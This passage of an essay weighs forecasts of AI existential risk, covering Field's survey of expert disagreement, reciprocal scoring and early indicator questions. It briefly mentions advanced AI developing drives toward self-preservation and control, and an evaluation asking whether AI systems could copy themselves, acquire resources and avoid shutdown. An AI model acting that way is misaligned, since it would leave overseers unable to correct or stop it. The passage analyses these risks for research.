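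The forecasts can also show whether a conclusion depends on whom we trust. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy uses the tournament's estimates to assess whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the dangers of the technology it creates. He treats them as the best available figures for biological catastrophe, without assuming that they are correct. His results differ greatly depending on whether he uses the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'. Karger advises being uncertain about the conclusion in such cases. If a policy looks worthwhile on both sets of figures, however, we don't need to choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly prefer policies that suit a range of estimates.

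### What divides AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a system that misbehaved, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

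The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Of all the respondents, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests that explaining such ideas would be a good way to start communicating the risks.

Ignorance may well account for some of the scepticism, but the survey can't show how much. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry may explain their familiarity with it. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning. The later project with 22 forecasters suggests that people can learn the other side's arguments thoroughly without being persuaded.

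The sample was also small and unusual. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship programme. These researchers made up 9% of the respondents, but their answers differed so much from everyone else's that they may account for a good part of the correlation.

The survey shows that worry about a risk and attention to it don't always go together. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They presumably think that the danger deserves work even though other people exaggerate it, and their answer to either question alone would have misrepresented their view.

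### Substitutes for waiting

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that humanity's survival to 2100 would barely distinguish an extinction forecast of 3% from one of 0.4%. It would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03. A prize for accuracy would therefore give a forecaster almost no reason to work out which figure is better, even if she expected to live long enough to receive it.

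*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes paying skilled forecasters for predicting one another's judgements, a method called reciprocal scoring. Suppose two teams can't communicate, and each earns more the closer its forecast is to the other's. If each team expects the other to study the evidence carefully, the best way to match the other's forecast is to do the same. The researchers can pay both teams as soon as the forecasts are in. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method worked as well as ordinary scoring in some practical cases, such as estimating the effects of Covid-19 policies.

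Rewarding teams for matching each other's forecasts works only if evidence is the easiest thing for them to agree on. Now that the tournament's medians are public, a team could repeat them and expect the other team to do the same. The forecasts would then converge without anyone learning anything new about the risk. Teams that share a bias would also be rewarded for it.

In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This doesn't necessarily support the sceptics, because it could happen if people overestimate how much others agree with them. Suppose the median forecast is 1% and everyone guesses a figure halfway between their own view and that median. Someone who believes 1% will guess exactly right, while someone who believes 15% will guess 8%. If most participants had believed 15%, the worried forecasters would have predicted others'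 forecasts best, whatever the true risk was.

Another approach is to look for early events on which the two camps disagree. In the project with 22 forecasters, participants said how they would change their estimates if various events happened by 2030. Learning the answer to even the most informative of these questions was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

For example, one question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that the best AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a "yes" would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave a "yes" only a 1% chance, so on average they expected the question to raise their estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A question like this is unlikely to settle the argument, even though a "yes" would be very informative.

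The tournament's questions for 2030 have the same weakness. One asks whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%. A "yes" would be evidence for the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but a "no" would be evidence for the superforecasters' by a factor of less than 1.1. The answer would also be evidence about progress in AI, not about how dangerous the new systems were.

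The two groups disagree more sharply about economic growth. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this may help explain their disagreement about danger, because people who expect AI to transform the economy abruptly are also less confident that regulators could keep up. Growth that fast would be hard to miss, and governments already measure it. But the forecasts run to 2100, so a few more years of ordinary growth would hardly change the odds.
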